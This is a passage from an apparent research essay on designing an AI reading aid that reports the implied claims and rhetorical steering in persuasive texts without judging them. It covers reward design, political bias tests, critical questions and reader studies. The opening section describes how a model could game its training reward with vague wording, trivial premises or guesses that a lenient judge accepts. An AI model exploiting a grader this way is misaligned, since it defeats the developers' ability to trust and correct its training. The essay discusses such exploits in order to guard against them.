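| The conclusion and the causal claim | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| The conclusion and "If the stated facts hold, the council was wrong to let the shelter open" | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "The letter suggests that something is wrong with the shelter and with how the council has behaved" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
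| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth output beats the third by replacing the causal claim with a trivial premise. Any output that includes the conclusion can get the 0.2 for validity by adding that premise. The fifth output gets its score because a lenient judge accepts the vague sentence as a match for the conclusion, the causal claim, the hint of secrecy and the accusation of favouritism. It also scores far higher than the second output, which is much more informative but contains one verdict. Training on this reward could produce a model that says as little and is as vague as possible.

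**Trivial premises.** A solver can detect the simplest kind of trivial premise. Of the premises that complete the argument, only a trivial one follows from "if P, then C", so the program can test for this and withhold the bonus. The model could get around the test by splitting the trivial premise into two, neither of which follows from "if P, then C", such as "if the stated facts hold, the shelter is harming the street" and "if the shelter is harming the street, the council was wrong to let it open".

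Pastor and Oostdijk's formal definition of an enthymeme draws a more useful distinction, dividing the missing parts of an argument into factual premises and conditionals that allow the step to the conclusion. The developer could reward factual premises that match the expert's list and give no extra reward for conditionals that merely complete the proof. Some conditionals deserve credit, such as "if a shelter drives out shops, it should close", which readers may well want to dispute. The expert's list should decide which ones count. The safest change is to drop L from the reward and use the logic check only for the separate list of what the argument requires.

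**Vague wording.** The developer can allow each reported statement to match only one item, which limits the vague sentence's score to 0.2. A stricter rule would require the statement and the item to imply each other. "Something is wrong with the shelter" loosely follows from "the shelter had something to do with the closures", but the reverse doesn't hold. A model trained on data like INLI might be able to check both directions.

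Edited letters provide a second defence. The developer could give credit for the causal claim only if the model says that the original letter implies the shelter harmed the shops and that the edited letter implies the parking charges did. An answer such as "Something on Mill Street has harmed the shops" would earn no credit because it fits both letters.

**Guessing.** The penalty for false alarms also needs care. Suppose the model thinks that a claim has probability p of being on the expert's list. If a correct report earns c and a false alarm costs f, reporting the claim pays on average when

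p > f ÷ (c + f).

With c and f both at 0.1, the model should report anything more likely than not to be on the list. But C is a share of the list, so each item earns more credit when the list is short. In a text with two equally weighted items, c is 0.5, and reporting a claim raises the expected reward whenever p is above 1/6. The reward would therefore encourage more guessing on texts with fewer implied claims. Making the penalty proportional to the credit for an item removes this effect. Neutral texts need their own rule because they have no implied claims to recover. An empty output could earn a fixed reward, and every false alarm could reduce it.

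These changes make the reward harder to exploit, but they don't make it verifiable. A person or a model still has to decide whether a statement matches the list, whether an unlisted statement is a false alarm or something the expert missed, and whether a phrase expresses a verdict. BERTScore isn't reliable enough for these decisions, since its correlation with the annotators' grades in the Italian study was only 0.40. A judge model would do better, but reinforcement learning tends to find answers that the judge wrongly accepts. The developer would have to keep comparing the judge's scores with human grades during training, and stop if the judge's scores kept rising while the human grades didn't.

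### Training all the abilities together

No published work appears to train a model to recover implied claims and report steering while withholding judgement. Stahl, Ziegenbein and colleagues (2025) come closest with the broad model in *ArgInstruct*. They wrote instructions for 105 tasks from 30 datasets about arguments, had a language model generate about 52,000 more tasks, and fine-tuned Google's Gemma on all of these along with general instructions. The model improved on argument tasks that were not in its training and kept its general abilities. The 105 tasks include detecting and reconstructing enthymemes. However, more than half come from datasets for assessing arguments, such as by rating an argument's quality or predicting which of two is more convincing, so training on them teaches the model to give verdicts that a reading aid should withhold.

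Other projects cover only steering. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) trained a detector for techniques such as name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear. The detector covers only six of the 18 techniques in its source data, partly because some of the others had as few as 15 examples. It also processes one sentence at a time, so it leaves out repetition and would have similar trouble with the ordering in the Mill Street letter.

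*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) deals with steering in models' own writing. It lists moves such as choosing verbs that cast doubt on one side's statements and affirm the other's, and hedging inconvenient facts while stating convenient ones flatly. To keep such moves out of a reading aid's reports, its developer could train it on matched letters and penalise differences in the reports' wording that the letters don't justify.

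The Argunauts method of relabelling failed answers could also be adapted for verdicts. Two outputs might be identical except that one says the letter "wrongly" implies a cause. The output without "wrongly" would be preferred when the instruction is to report what the letter conveys, and the other when the instruction is to assess the letter. Training on both preferences would teach the model to distinguish reporting from assessing, so it could still give an opinion on the shelter to a reader who asked for one.

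## What counts as a verdict, and whether a model can withhold one

A developer who wants a model to withhold verdicts needs a way to recognise them. A verdict can concern the truth of a claim, the strength of an argument, the author's honesty or what the reader should do, and a text can do well on one of these and badly on another. The shelter may have caused the shops to close even if the letter argues this poorly, and the writer may be sincere but wrong. A reader who rejects the whole argument may still have good reason to go to the next council meeting and ask who approved the shelter.

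A model might write any of these sentences about the Mill Street letter:

| Sentence | What could show it to be wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The letter suggests that the shelter caused the closures. | The letter's words | None |
| The letter falsely suggests that the shelter caused the closures. | Evidence of why the shops closed | On truth |
| The timing does little to show that the shelter was to blame. | A different standard of evidence | On the argument's strength |
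| The letter gives no other evidence that the shelter was to blame. | The letter's words | Hard case |
| The letter uses the loaded word "outsiders". | How people usually take the word | Hard case |
| The letter manipulates its readers. | The writer's beliefs and intentions | On honesty |
| Readers should ignore the letter. | The readers' own aims, among much else | On what to do |

One test for a verdict is to imagine the facts changing while the letter stays the same. If a landlord's emails showed that a rent rise had closed all three shops, "suggests" would be as accurate as before, but "falsely suggests" would become justified. "Manipulates" also counts as a verdict under this test, because its accuracy depends on what the writer believed. The test misses verdicts on an argument's strength, which may depend only on the words. For those, the developer has to ask whether the sentence measures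 the letter against a standard of good reasoning.

A single verb can convey a verdict. "The letter points out that the shelter caused the closures" presupposes that the shelter did cause them, and "reveals" would do the same. "Insinuates" portrays the writer as sly. "Suggests" and "implies" are less likely to convey a verdict.

### Two hard cases

Taken literally, "The letter gives no other evidence" describes the letter's three sentences, and anyone can check it. But a reader will assume that the model mentions the missing evidence because it matters, and will conclude that the letter is weak. The model could cancel this implicature by adding "as is usual in a letter of three sentences", which would be consistent but odd. The word "other" also presupposes that the timing is some evidence, which a sceptic might dispute.

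A fixed format would remove much of the criticism. For every claim in every text, the reading aid could list the support the text offers. The entry for the causal claim would be "the order of events", and for a more careful letter it might be "the order of events, and two shopkeepers' accounts of lost trade". Readers could compare the entries and decide how much support is enough.

"Loaded" is harder, because it combines a fact about how people take a word with a hint that the writer should have chosen another. The facts about Mill Street may matter too, since the writer could defend "outsiders" as accurate if everyone in the shelter came from another town. The reading aid could instead report that "outsiders" describes people as not belonging, whereas "people who use the shelter" would not. It would still have to choose which phrase to use as a comparison, since even "people who use the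 shelter" sounds cold beside a charity's "guests".

### Verdicts in the training labels

A developer can remove verdict words from a model's output and still train the model on verdicts. The annotators of the Italian speeches marked only what they thought speakers had conveyed in bad faith. A model trained on their annotations might write neutral sentences, but only about the kind of content they had judged to be in bad faith.

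Definitions of fallacies often contain verdicts, as the label "causal oversimplification" does. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) defines an ad hominem as an "excessive" attack and an appeal to emotion as manipulation. Its list of 20 fallacies also includes "doubt", which means questioning somebody's credibility, so asking whether an expert has a conflict of interest is a fallacy under that definition.

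Experts disagree about such labels even after discussing them. Two experts spent about 380 hours on 1,440 Italian social media posts, including five rounds of annotation and discussion. They corrected slips but kept differences of interpretation. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.62 on which words contained a fallacy and 0.54 when the type had to match too. They agreed most on doubt (0.71) and slogans (0.71), and least on vagueness (0.37) and cherry picking (0.34), which is hard to recognize without knowing what evidence the author left out. Loaded language, the label they used most often, scored 0.44.

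### How judgement returns through selection

Even if a developer solves all these problems, so that every sentence the model writes describes the text, the model still has to choose which passages to mention and how strongly to word each conclusion. Over thousands of texts, it may flag one side more than the other. A reading aid could therefore take sides even if all its notes were accurate, as a newspaper can while printing only accurate stories.

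The choice of passages depends heavily on what the developer tells the model to look for. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans rate news articles for "linguistic bias" on a scale from 1 to 6, but gave different people different definitions of the term. The average rating was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that obscures or stresses who did something, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. In the Mill Street text, a model given the grammar definition might flag "three shops have closed", which doesn't say who or what closed them, while a model given the labels definition would flag only "outsiders".

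Neither making a definition longer nor the raters' politics had much effect. Four language models reacted to the change of definition about 1.3 to 4 times as strongly as people did. People who had the same definition of linguistic bias disagreed widely (an alpha of 0.17), so these are differences between averages and don't mean that any one article has a stable score.

Models can word a text's implications too strongly or too weakly. In earlier experiments, they exaggerated speakers' hostility and strengthened the posts they edited. On political labels, they tend towards the middle. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, gave nine models 12,000 news articles, divided equally between left, centre and right. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the reference label 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. All the commercial models overused "centre". A reading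 aid with this tendency might report that the Mill Street letter "raises concerns about the shelter", which wouldn't tell the reader what the letter implies.

Unequal treatment of political sides is the most serious form of the objection, and a party's name alone can cause it. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, asked four models whether statements from Austrian manifestos were positive or negative about immigration. One was "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." The researchers showed each statement without a party name and then with each of four parties' names. The Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and the far-right Freedom Party's name made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. The models reacted to all four names, while human coders in an earlier experiment had reacted to these two but not to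 those of the centre-left and centre-right parties.

Some of this may be good interpretation, since "modern" could well mean different things to the Greens and the Freedom Party. But a reader who asks what a statement conveys wants to know about its words, and a model that relies on the party's reputation will miss it when the party says something new. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) report a result that is harder to explain innocently. Every model they tested agreed less with a statement when they attributed it to a Chinese person.

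The direction of the errors varies by topic and model. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) scored the political lean of four models' mistakes about news articles from −1 (left) to 1 (right). On elections, all four leaned right, by 0.15 to 0.48. On race and racism, three leaned left, by 0.49 to 0.61. On immigration, GPT's mistakes leaned right (0.23) and Gemini's leaned left (−0.12). A correction that made a reading aid fair on elections might therefore make it less fair on race.

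Instructions can also produce a slant. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that two larger models, when given a political persona, were more sensitive to hate speech against their assigned side.

### When unequal flags are fair

A model may flag one side's texts more often because the texts differ, so an unequal count doesn't by itself show that the model is biased. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o's ratings of slant in American television news to train a smaller model, which scored 408,464 episodes from 2013 to 2025. More than 90% of Fox News episodes were clearly partisan, compared with about 55% of MSNBC's and 30% of CNN's. Fox also used the most inflammatory language. Human raters largely agreed with the scores, and four other models with different political leanings reproduced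 the main findings. A reading aid that flagged equal numbers of Fox and CNN episodes would probably be unfair to one of them.

Social media companies face the same question. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Social media users' actions rather than biased policies could drive differences* describes a *Nature* study that concluded that conservative users' higher suspension rate could result from their sharing more misinformation. The total also depends on who submits the texts. On X, volunteers attach corrections called Community Notes to posts, and other users can request them. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), volunteers more often annotate Republicans' posts, while other users disproportionately request notes on Democrats' posts. If a reading aid runs only when a reader asks for it, its record will partly reflect which texts its readers suspect.

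Matched letters can separate the two explanations. Suppose the aid flags 60 of 100 letters against the shelter and 40 of 100 letters for it, a difference of 20. Testers then rewrite every letter to argue for the other side with the same rhetorical moves, and run the aid again. Call the first difference d₁ and the second d₂, counting letters against the shelter minus letters for it both times:

effect of the side = (d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2

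effect of the letters' own moves = (d₁ − d₂) ÷ 2

If the second run flags 40 letters against the shelter and 60 for it, d₂ is −20 and the letters account for the whole difference. If it flags 60 and 40 again, the side accounts for all of it. If it flags 50 and 50, each accounts for 10.

### Uniform rules, alternative readings and published tests

The simplest reply to the selection objection is to apply the same rule to every text. The developer can publish the list of moves that the aid reports, and hide authors' names and parties from the model unless the text can't be understood without them. This addresses favouritism in applying the rule, but the rule itself can still favour one side. Dutta and colleagues found that Fox spent more effort reinforcing Republican views than attacking Democratic ones, while MSNBC and CNN attacked Republicans more than they supported Democrats. A rule that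 covered only attacks would understate how partisan Fox was relative to the other two.

A similar imbalance affects summaries. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that the browsers softened some partisan stances more than others. This was partly because attacks on Democrats often appeared as a secondary theme in articles praising Republicans, and summaries easily lose secondary themes. A reading aid that reported only each text's main conclusion would omit such themes too.

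A second reply is to show more than one reading. The aid could give both possible conclusions of the Mill Street letter, with the words that support each. Researchers are beginning to score models against more than one reading. *Fallacy Detection in Italian Social Media Texts Task* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes a contest that compared each system with each of two experts' labels separately and averaged the results, though only two of the seven teams used the experts' disagreement. But an alternative reading can help someone who insinuates, because an aid that always added "or the writer may only be recording dates" would supply the writer's excuse in advance.

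The third reply is to publish the results of swap tests, such as the one with matched letters. *Poli-Bias* (2026) shows how to make such a test harder to dispute. It swapped the countries in questions about international conflicts and had a judge model score each pair of answers on five kinds of bias. The judge had to quote both answers and name the favoured country. Hiding the countries' names from the judge changed the scores only slightly, and two people who hadn't seen the judge's scores gave reasonably similar ones on 50 pairs.

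A model can pass such a test by being unhelpful to everyone, so *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* scores models both on whether they use similar rhetoric about opposing topics and on whether their answers are helpful. In training, it multiplies a balance score by a helpfulness score, so a broken or useless answer gets no reward however balanced it is. After training on about 1,000 prompts, Qwen3-14B's score for similar rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The prompts asked the model to argue about subjects such as socialism and capitalism, so the gains may not carry over to describing other people's arguments. The method would suit a reading aid if the helpfulness score were replaced with a score for how much of the expert's list the model recovers.

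A judge model's scores can be skewed to one side politically. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judges, chosen for their different leanings, a left-wing answer, a right-wing answer and a balanced one. On a scale where positive scores mean left, the averages were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. A tester who took zero as neutral would classify the balanced answer as left-wing. Subtracting one matched output's score from the other's removes this kind of offset if it is the same for both.

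*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the values developers train into models push them to the left. If so, no developer can promise a model without opinions. But the reading aid only needs to keep its opinions out of its reports, and a swap test can measure whether it does, regardless of what the model would say about the shelter if asked.

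### Questions in place of statements

A model could also ask about an argument's weak points instead of describing its assumptions. Walton's argumentation schemes include critical questions for this purpose, and Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, proposed having language models write them. They argue that models have outdated knowledge and sometimes invent facts, and that people don't always agree on what is true. Asking a question avoids all three problems because the model doesn't have to answer it.

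Their first example is the argument that Americans lose their jobs when people pour into the country. It fits the scheme for arguing from cause to effect, which asks how strong the generalisation is and whether other factors are at work. The second fits practical reasoning, the scheme for arguing from a goal to an action. For Mill Street, the two schemes would give questions like these:

- How strong is the generalisation that shops close when a night shelter opens nearby?
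- Could something else have closed these three shops?
- Is there another way to help the remaining shops?
- What else would happen if the shelter closed?

Calvo Figueras and Agerri found that questions from the schemes mostly concern the links between premises, while models' questions more often ask for evidence or definitions. A model might add a question such as "Who counts as an outsider?"

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) presents a larger benchmark of 220 passages from debates and online discussions, with 4,976 questions about them, some from Walton's templates and some from a language model. A question is useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. It is invalid if, for example, it would fit any text or only tests reading comprehension. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled 61% of the questions useful, 23% unhelpful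 and 16% invalid. Their agreement in the last practice round, measured by kappa, was 0.54.

In a 2025 contest on this benchmark, systems had to write three useful questions for each passage. Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, won with a system in which one model writes candidate questions and another selects the best three. Human graders gave their best entry 67.6 out of 100, so about two in three of its questions were useful. In their development tests, the selecting model chose useful questions 59.3% of the time, only slightly more often than a random choice from the same candidates (55.9%). A perfect selector would have reached 93.5%. These three percentages come from automatic scoring, which left many questions ungraded.

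The model could therefore write good questions but had trouble recognising them. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked models to label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid, no model's kappa with the human labels exceeded 0.1. Deciding which question could damage an argument comes close to judging the argument. Models also agreed only weakly with experts about which criticisms in peer reviews were correct.

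Questions can insinuate as well as statements can. The Mill Street letter does this with "When will it stop", and a model could do the same with "Why does the letter hide the earlier closures?", which presupposes that the writer knew of some and concealed them. "Does the writer own property on Mill Street?" presupposes nothing so damaging but still raises suspicion. Even the benchmark's illustration of good questions includes "Might Dr. Smith be biased?"

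The benchmark's rules offer some protection because they reject any question that introduces concepts absent from the passage. That would exclude the question about property, but it might also exclude "Did rents on Mill Street rise?", which a reader could find very useful. "What else changed on Mill Street after March?" keeps most of that value without suggesting an answer. A developer can also test questions for presuppositions, as with any other sentence, and use the same templates for letters on both sides.

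Critical questions are less neutral than a reconstruction. They invite doubt about any text they accompany, even a sound one, and they are labelled "useful" for doing so. A reading aid should probably offer them separately, to readers who have seen what the letter implies and want help assessing it.

### Silence about a plain falsehood

Suppose that no shop on Mill Street has closed since March. The reading aid would still report that the letter blames the shelter for three closures, and would note the word "since". Critics could call this false balance, which means treating a baseless claim as a respectable side of a debate. A calm, detailed analysis may make the letter look worth taking seriously. The reader would understand how the letter steers people but would not learn that no shop had closed since March. If the model has this information, or could find it in seconds, withholding it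 is hard to describe as respect for the reader.

Defenders can answer that the aid describes one text without comparing sides or endorsing any, much as a translator does, and nobody expects a translator to correct a speech. They can also argue that verdicts are uncertain. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a study by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts on X. Any two of them agreed 59.3% of the time, and the chatbot Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. These figures justify modesty about contested posts, but they are weak evidence about plain falsehoods, on which agreement is presumably much higher. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* describes agreement between professional fact-checking organisations as typically high.

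The defenders' better argument is that if the aid corrects the claim about three shops when it is false, readers will reasonably infer that a letter without a correction has passed a check. The aid would then have to check everything, and somebody would have to decide which falsehoods are plain enough to mention. Readers who distrust that person's politics would lose their reason to trust the rest of the output.

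The aid could meet much of the objection while keeping interpretation separate from fact-checking. Every output could include a notice that the letter's claims have not been checked, a list of those that evidence could settle, and an offer to look them up. The findings would appear separately, with their sources, so readers could distinguish what the letter implies from what the sources show about Mill Street.

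This doesn't help readers who never ask. That seems acceptable for a letter about a shelter, but it is not for a leaflet implying that diabetics can stop taking insulin, because a reader who misses the offer could die. A developer should make an exception for such cases and announce it in advance, even though this compromises the rule against verdicts.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

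A reading aid built on a commercial model also inherits its developer's rules. Anthropic writes in *Claude's constitution* that it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because a rule followed rigidly can defeat its own purpose. It accepts that rules are more predictable and easier to evaluate, and favours them where mistakes would be very serious or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. A ban on verdicts is also predictable and easy to check, but rigidly obeying it in the insulin case would be wrong.

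Under the constitution, Claude should give balanced information on politics and, by default, not volunteer opinions on contested issues. It should respect people's right to reach their own conclusions and must not use persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses. But it should also avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. A reading aid that never pointed out a plain falsehood would therefore be more reticent than Claude normally is.

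OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the 2025 version, says models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that, under that version, models may not steer users by selectively emphasising or omitting perspectives, and developers may not present a model as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda. These rules would seem to allow a reading aid that openly declines to check facts, but not one that quietly reports more steering in one party's leaflets than in matched leaflets from the other.

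The same version let users change some of these defaults. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules, alongside presenting perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. A reader could therefore ask for a verdict on the shelter and get one.

Such documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, and the models often fall short. In the paired political tests of *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 76.3% for helpfulness but 38.0% for using similar rhetoric about opposing sides. A developer who builds a reading aid on a model like this would need to run swap tests on the finished product, regardless of the model's published rules.

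## Whether readers remain the judges

A swap test can show that a reading aid treats both sides alike, but it involves no readers, so it can't check the fourth premise of the case, that people who see a text's unstated content written out will assess it instead of absorbing it. That premise would fail for the Mill Street letter if people read an accurate and neutral note, "the letter implies that the shelter caused the closures," and came away believing that the shelter did cause them.

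### What would show that readers are judging

The most direct evidence would be that people with the aid are better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Researchers call this discernment. They measure it as the share of good items that people accept minus the share of bad items that they accept. Suppose people read 100 letters whose conclusions have good support and 100 whose conclusions don't:

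| Readers | Accept well-supported conclusions | Accept poorly supported conclusions | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| With an aid that improves their judgement | 62% | 30% | 32 points |
| With an aid that makes them suspicious of everything | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| With an aid that makes implied claims more convincing | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

The suspicious readers are no better than before at telling the two kinds of letter apart. In a study that used only poorly supported letters, their suspicion would look like an improvement, because their acceptance of those letters fell from 45% to 25%.

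Readers' opinions should also not shift towards the aid's leanings. To test this, researchers could build two versions of the aid on models with different political leanings, give each version to a random half of the readers, and compare what the two halves think of the shelter afterwards.

Readers who judge for themselves will also reject the aid's interpretation when it is wrong. Researchers could test this by planting a false note, such as "the letter implies that homeless people are criminals", among accurate ones. They would also have to measure whether readers accept the accurate notes, because someone who rejects every note would reject the false one too.

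The strictest test is whether people who have used the aid can judge new letters without it weeks later, at least as well as people who never had it. The premise doesn't strictly require them to pass, since someone who always has the aid can manage without the skill. But a reader who has lost the skill will find it hard to notice when the aid is wrong.

### Tools that give an answer

The early experiments tested tools that deliver verdicts. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw fact-checks written by people, a third saw fact-checks written by ChatGPT 3.5, and a fourth could click to see ChatGPT's fact-checks.

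The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points, mainly because people believed more of the true headlines. Participants who always saw ChatGPT's fact-checks did no better than those who saw none; their discernment was 4.5 points lower, a difference that could be chance. ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it labelled only three of the true ones true, four false and 13 uncertain. When it wrongly labelled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by almost 13 points, so many readers evidently didn't reject its mistakes.

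ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and a current model with web search would make fewer such errors. But when ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in that headline rose by 9 points, which still matters for a tool that withholds verdicts. Its unsure replies often included a phrase like "It is possible that", which some readers may have taken as mild support. A reading aid that describes the claim about the shelter without saying whether it is true might also increase belief in it. The evidence is thin, because ChatGPT was unsure about only two false headlines. Still, a developer should test with real readers whether a notice that the letter's claims are unchecked prevents this effect.

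The success of the human fact-checks complicates the case for withholding verdicts. Reliable verdicts improved people's discernment a good deal, and no tool that withholds them has matched that result in a comparable test. But discernment can also rise because people copy the right answers, so the improvement alone doesn't show that they are judging for themselves.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested how people judge news once an AI stops giving them answers. The 67 participants had sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, they judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

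Talking to GPT-4o raised accuracy by an average of 21 points, but the results don't show any lasting improvement. Accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to GPT-4o, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. So part of the larger decline may come from tiredness, or from a reliance on the AI that wore off between sessions. Everyone in the study used the AI, so boredom with the task could also explain some of it.

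Participants changed their minds in 81% of the conversations where they started out wrong, and kept their view in 99% of those where they started out right. But Rani and colleagues had removed the six items that the AI misclassified, so people who agreed with it every time would have done even better. The study therefore can't show whether participants would have used their own judgement to reject the AI's mistakes.

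*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) showed participants AI-generated answers, 70% of them correct, along with one of three kinds of supporting information. Someone who relied on the answers appropriately would accept about 70% of them. Participants whose supporting information came from a language model accepted more answers than the other groups did, and trusted the AI that had written the answers more. Across all participants, trust in that AI correlated with accepting its answers (r = 0.57), while trust in the supporting information did not.

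If a reading aid had the same effect, a clear explanation of the Mill Street letter would make people trust the letter more. The comparison is loose, because the supporting information was meant to help people check an answer, whereas a reading aid's notes describe someone else's persuasive text.

### Tools that leave the answer to the reader

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to comparing tools that give verdicts with tools that don't. Its participants, 210 according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, judged whether statements were logically valid. One group received an AI's recommendation with an explanation, another received the information reframed as a question, and a third received no feedback. In the Mill Street example, the explanation might be "This doesn't follow, because shops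 close for many reasons", and the question might be "If shops close after a shelter opens, does it follow that the shelter closed them?"

People who received questions spotted invalid statements better than the other two groups, and they wanted more information before deciding. This supports the fourth premise, with two reservations. A question like the one about the shops hints strongly at its answer, so people may have followed the hint instead of reasoning it out themselves. The reported gain is for invalid statements, which people would also catch more often if the questions just made them more suspicious. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends such questions to designers of AI products, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's users.

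A later experiment suggests another way to write the notes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably give. These explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than one-sided explanations did, without reducing accuracy. The experiment studied decisions rather than reading, but a reading aid could use the same form: "Many readers will take 'since' to mean that the shelter caused the closures. The letter states only that they came later." This note contrasts two readings without judging the shelter or the writer.

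Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025), in *Iffy-Or-Not*, built a browser extension that highlights passages containing any of five common fallacies, suggests web searches and asks questions about the passage. One design goal was to help users reach their own conclusions without judging whether content is true, although labelling a passage as a fallacy is a judgement of its reasoning. Eighteen people used the extension on one discussion from a Reddit debate forum and read another without it.

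Participants said the extension made them more attentive, and it also made them more cynical about what it highlighted. They opened an average of 1.1 links from their browser with the extension and 2.6 without it. They may have opened fewer links only because the extension's summaries of web pages were convenient, but this still means they more often saw the evidence through the tool.

The interviews revealed several ways in which a reader might stop judging:

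- One participant worried that people would concentrate on the highlighted parts and assume that everything else was accurate. Researchers call this the implied truth effect.
- Three participants thought they had committed the "fallacy fallacy", which means treating a claim as false because somebody has argued for it badly.
- One participant wanted simple answers and disliked getting more questions.

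More encouragingly, another participant said that after seeing the same fallacies repeatedly, they could find them without help. People who enjoy effortful thinking less tended to use the extension more (a correlation of −0.59), and they may be the people who most need it. But Lim and colleagues studied what people did and thought, and didn't measure whether anyone became better at telling good comments from bad ones.

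Lim and colleagues suggest asking people to read a text before opening the highlights, perhaps with a short delay in between. That would suit a reading aid, since people who have already decided what the Mill Street letter implies can compare their reading with the model's. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this order has a disadvantage, because people tend to resist correction once they have formed a first impression.

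Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CoNewsReader*, measured what people wrote after reading. Their tool summarises a news post on social media, sorts the comments underneath by type and uses them to generate critical questions. Twenty-four university students read two posts with the tool and two without it, for eight minutes each, and then had four minutes to write what they had understood and thought. Two researchers scored the writing out of 5 without knowing which version the student had used:

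| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the news | 2.81 | 3.44 |
| Range of perspectives | 2.94 | 3.48 |
| Clarity of reasoning | 2.98 | 3.58 |
| Support for the student's views | 2.90 | 3.28 |

These are clear gains for such a small study. However, students could have scored higher by repeating points from the summary or the questions, and because Yuan and colleagues tested all the features together, it is unclear which one helped. The students also became more confident in their writing (from 4.17 to 5.08 out of 7). One said that seeing other people agree made her think she was "thinking from the right perspective". Agreement in the comments under a post is poor evidence of that, and the study didn't test whether the extra confidence was justified.

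### Teaching the skill instead

Psychologists have also tried to teach people to spot implied claims without a tool. Richard Harris found in the 1970s that warning listeners about implied claims in advertisements only partly helped. In 1980, K. J. Bruno published a procedure for training adults and adolescents to tell assertions from implications, and Bruno and Harris studied how repeating an advertisement affects the same ability. Harris and colleagues later examined whether training transfers to new material. Transfer is also the right test for a reading aid. Someone who has seen its notes on 50 letters should be able to read the next letter without notes and notice that "since" doesn't mean "because" there.

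Argument maps, which diagram claims and the links between them, can also help readers. *Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and Bhatia, 2026) cites earlier research showing that maps significantly improve students' comprehension of arguments. But a student may understand exactly how the Mill Street argument fits together and still accept it too readily. Students who draw their own maps also practise analysing arguments, whereas a reading aid does the analysis for them.

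This difference matches a distinction that Bhatia and colleagues take from Krakauer, between complementary and competitive tools. A complementary tool works like a coach and leaves its users with more skill, while a competitive tool does the task for them and leaves them no more skilled than before. In their own system, which they designed to be complementary, students write an argument while AI agents ask them questions and diagram what they have written. Nobody has yet tested whether students learn from it. A reading aid that displays a finished table of premises is competitive. It would be more complementary if it first asked the reader, "What does this letter want you to conclude?" and showed the table only after the reader answered.

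### What the studies measured

| Study | What it measured | What that can show |
|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues | Belief in true and false headlines, including ones the tool got wrong | Discernment, and readiness to reject mistakes |
| Rani and colleagues | Accuracy with the AI and without it, over four weeks | Discernment, and whether skill lasts |
| *To Believe or Not To Believe* | Acceptance of right and wrong answers | Readiness to reject mistakes |
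| Danry and colleagues | Accuracy in judging whether statements are valid | Discernment |
| *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* | People's own decision-making skill | Whether people learn from the tool |
| Lim and colleagues | Use of the tool, ratings and interviews | How people think it affects them |
| Yuan and colleagues | Quality of writing after using the tool | Comprehension and reasoning with the tool's help |

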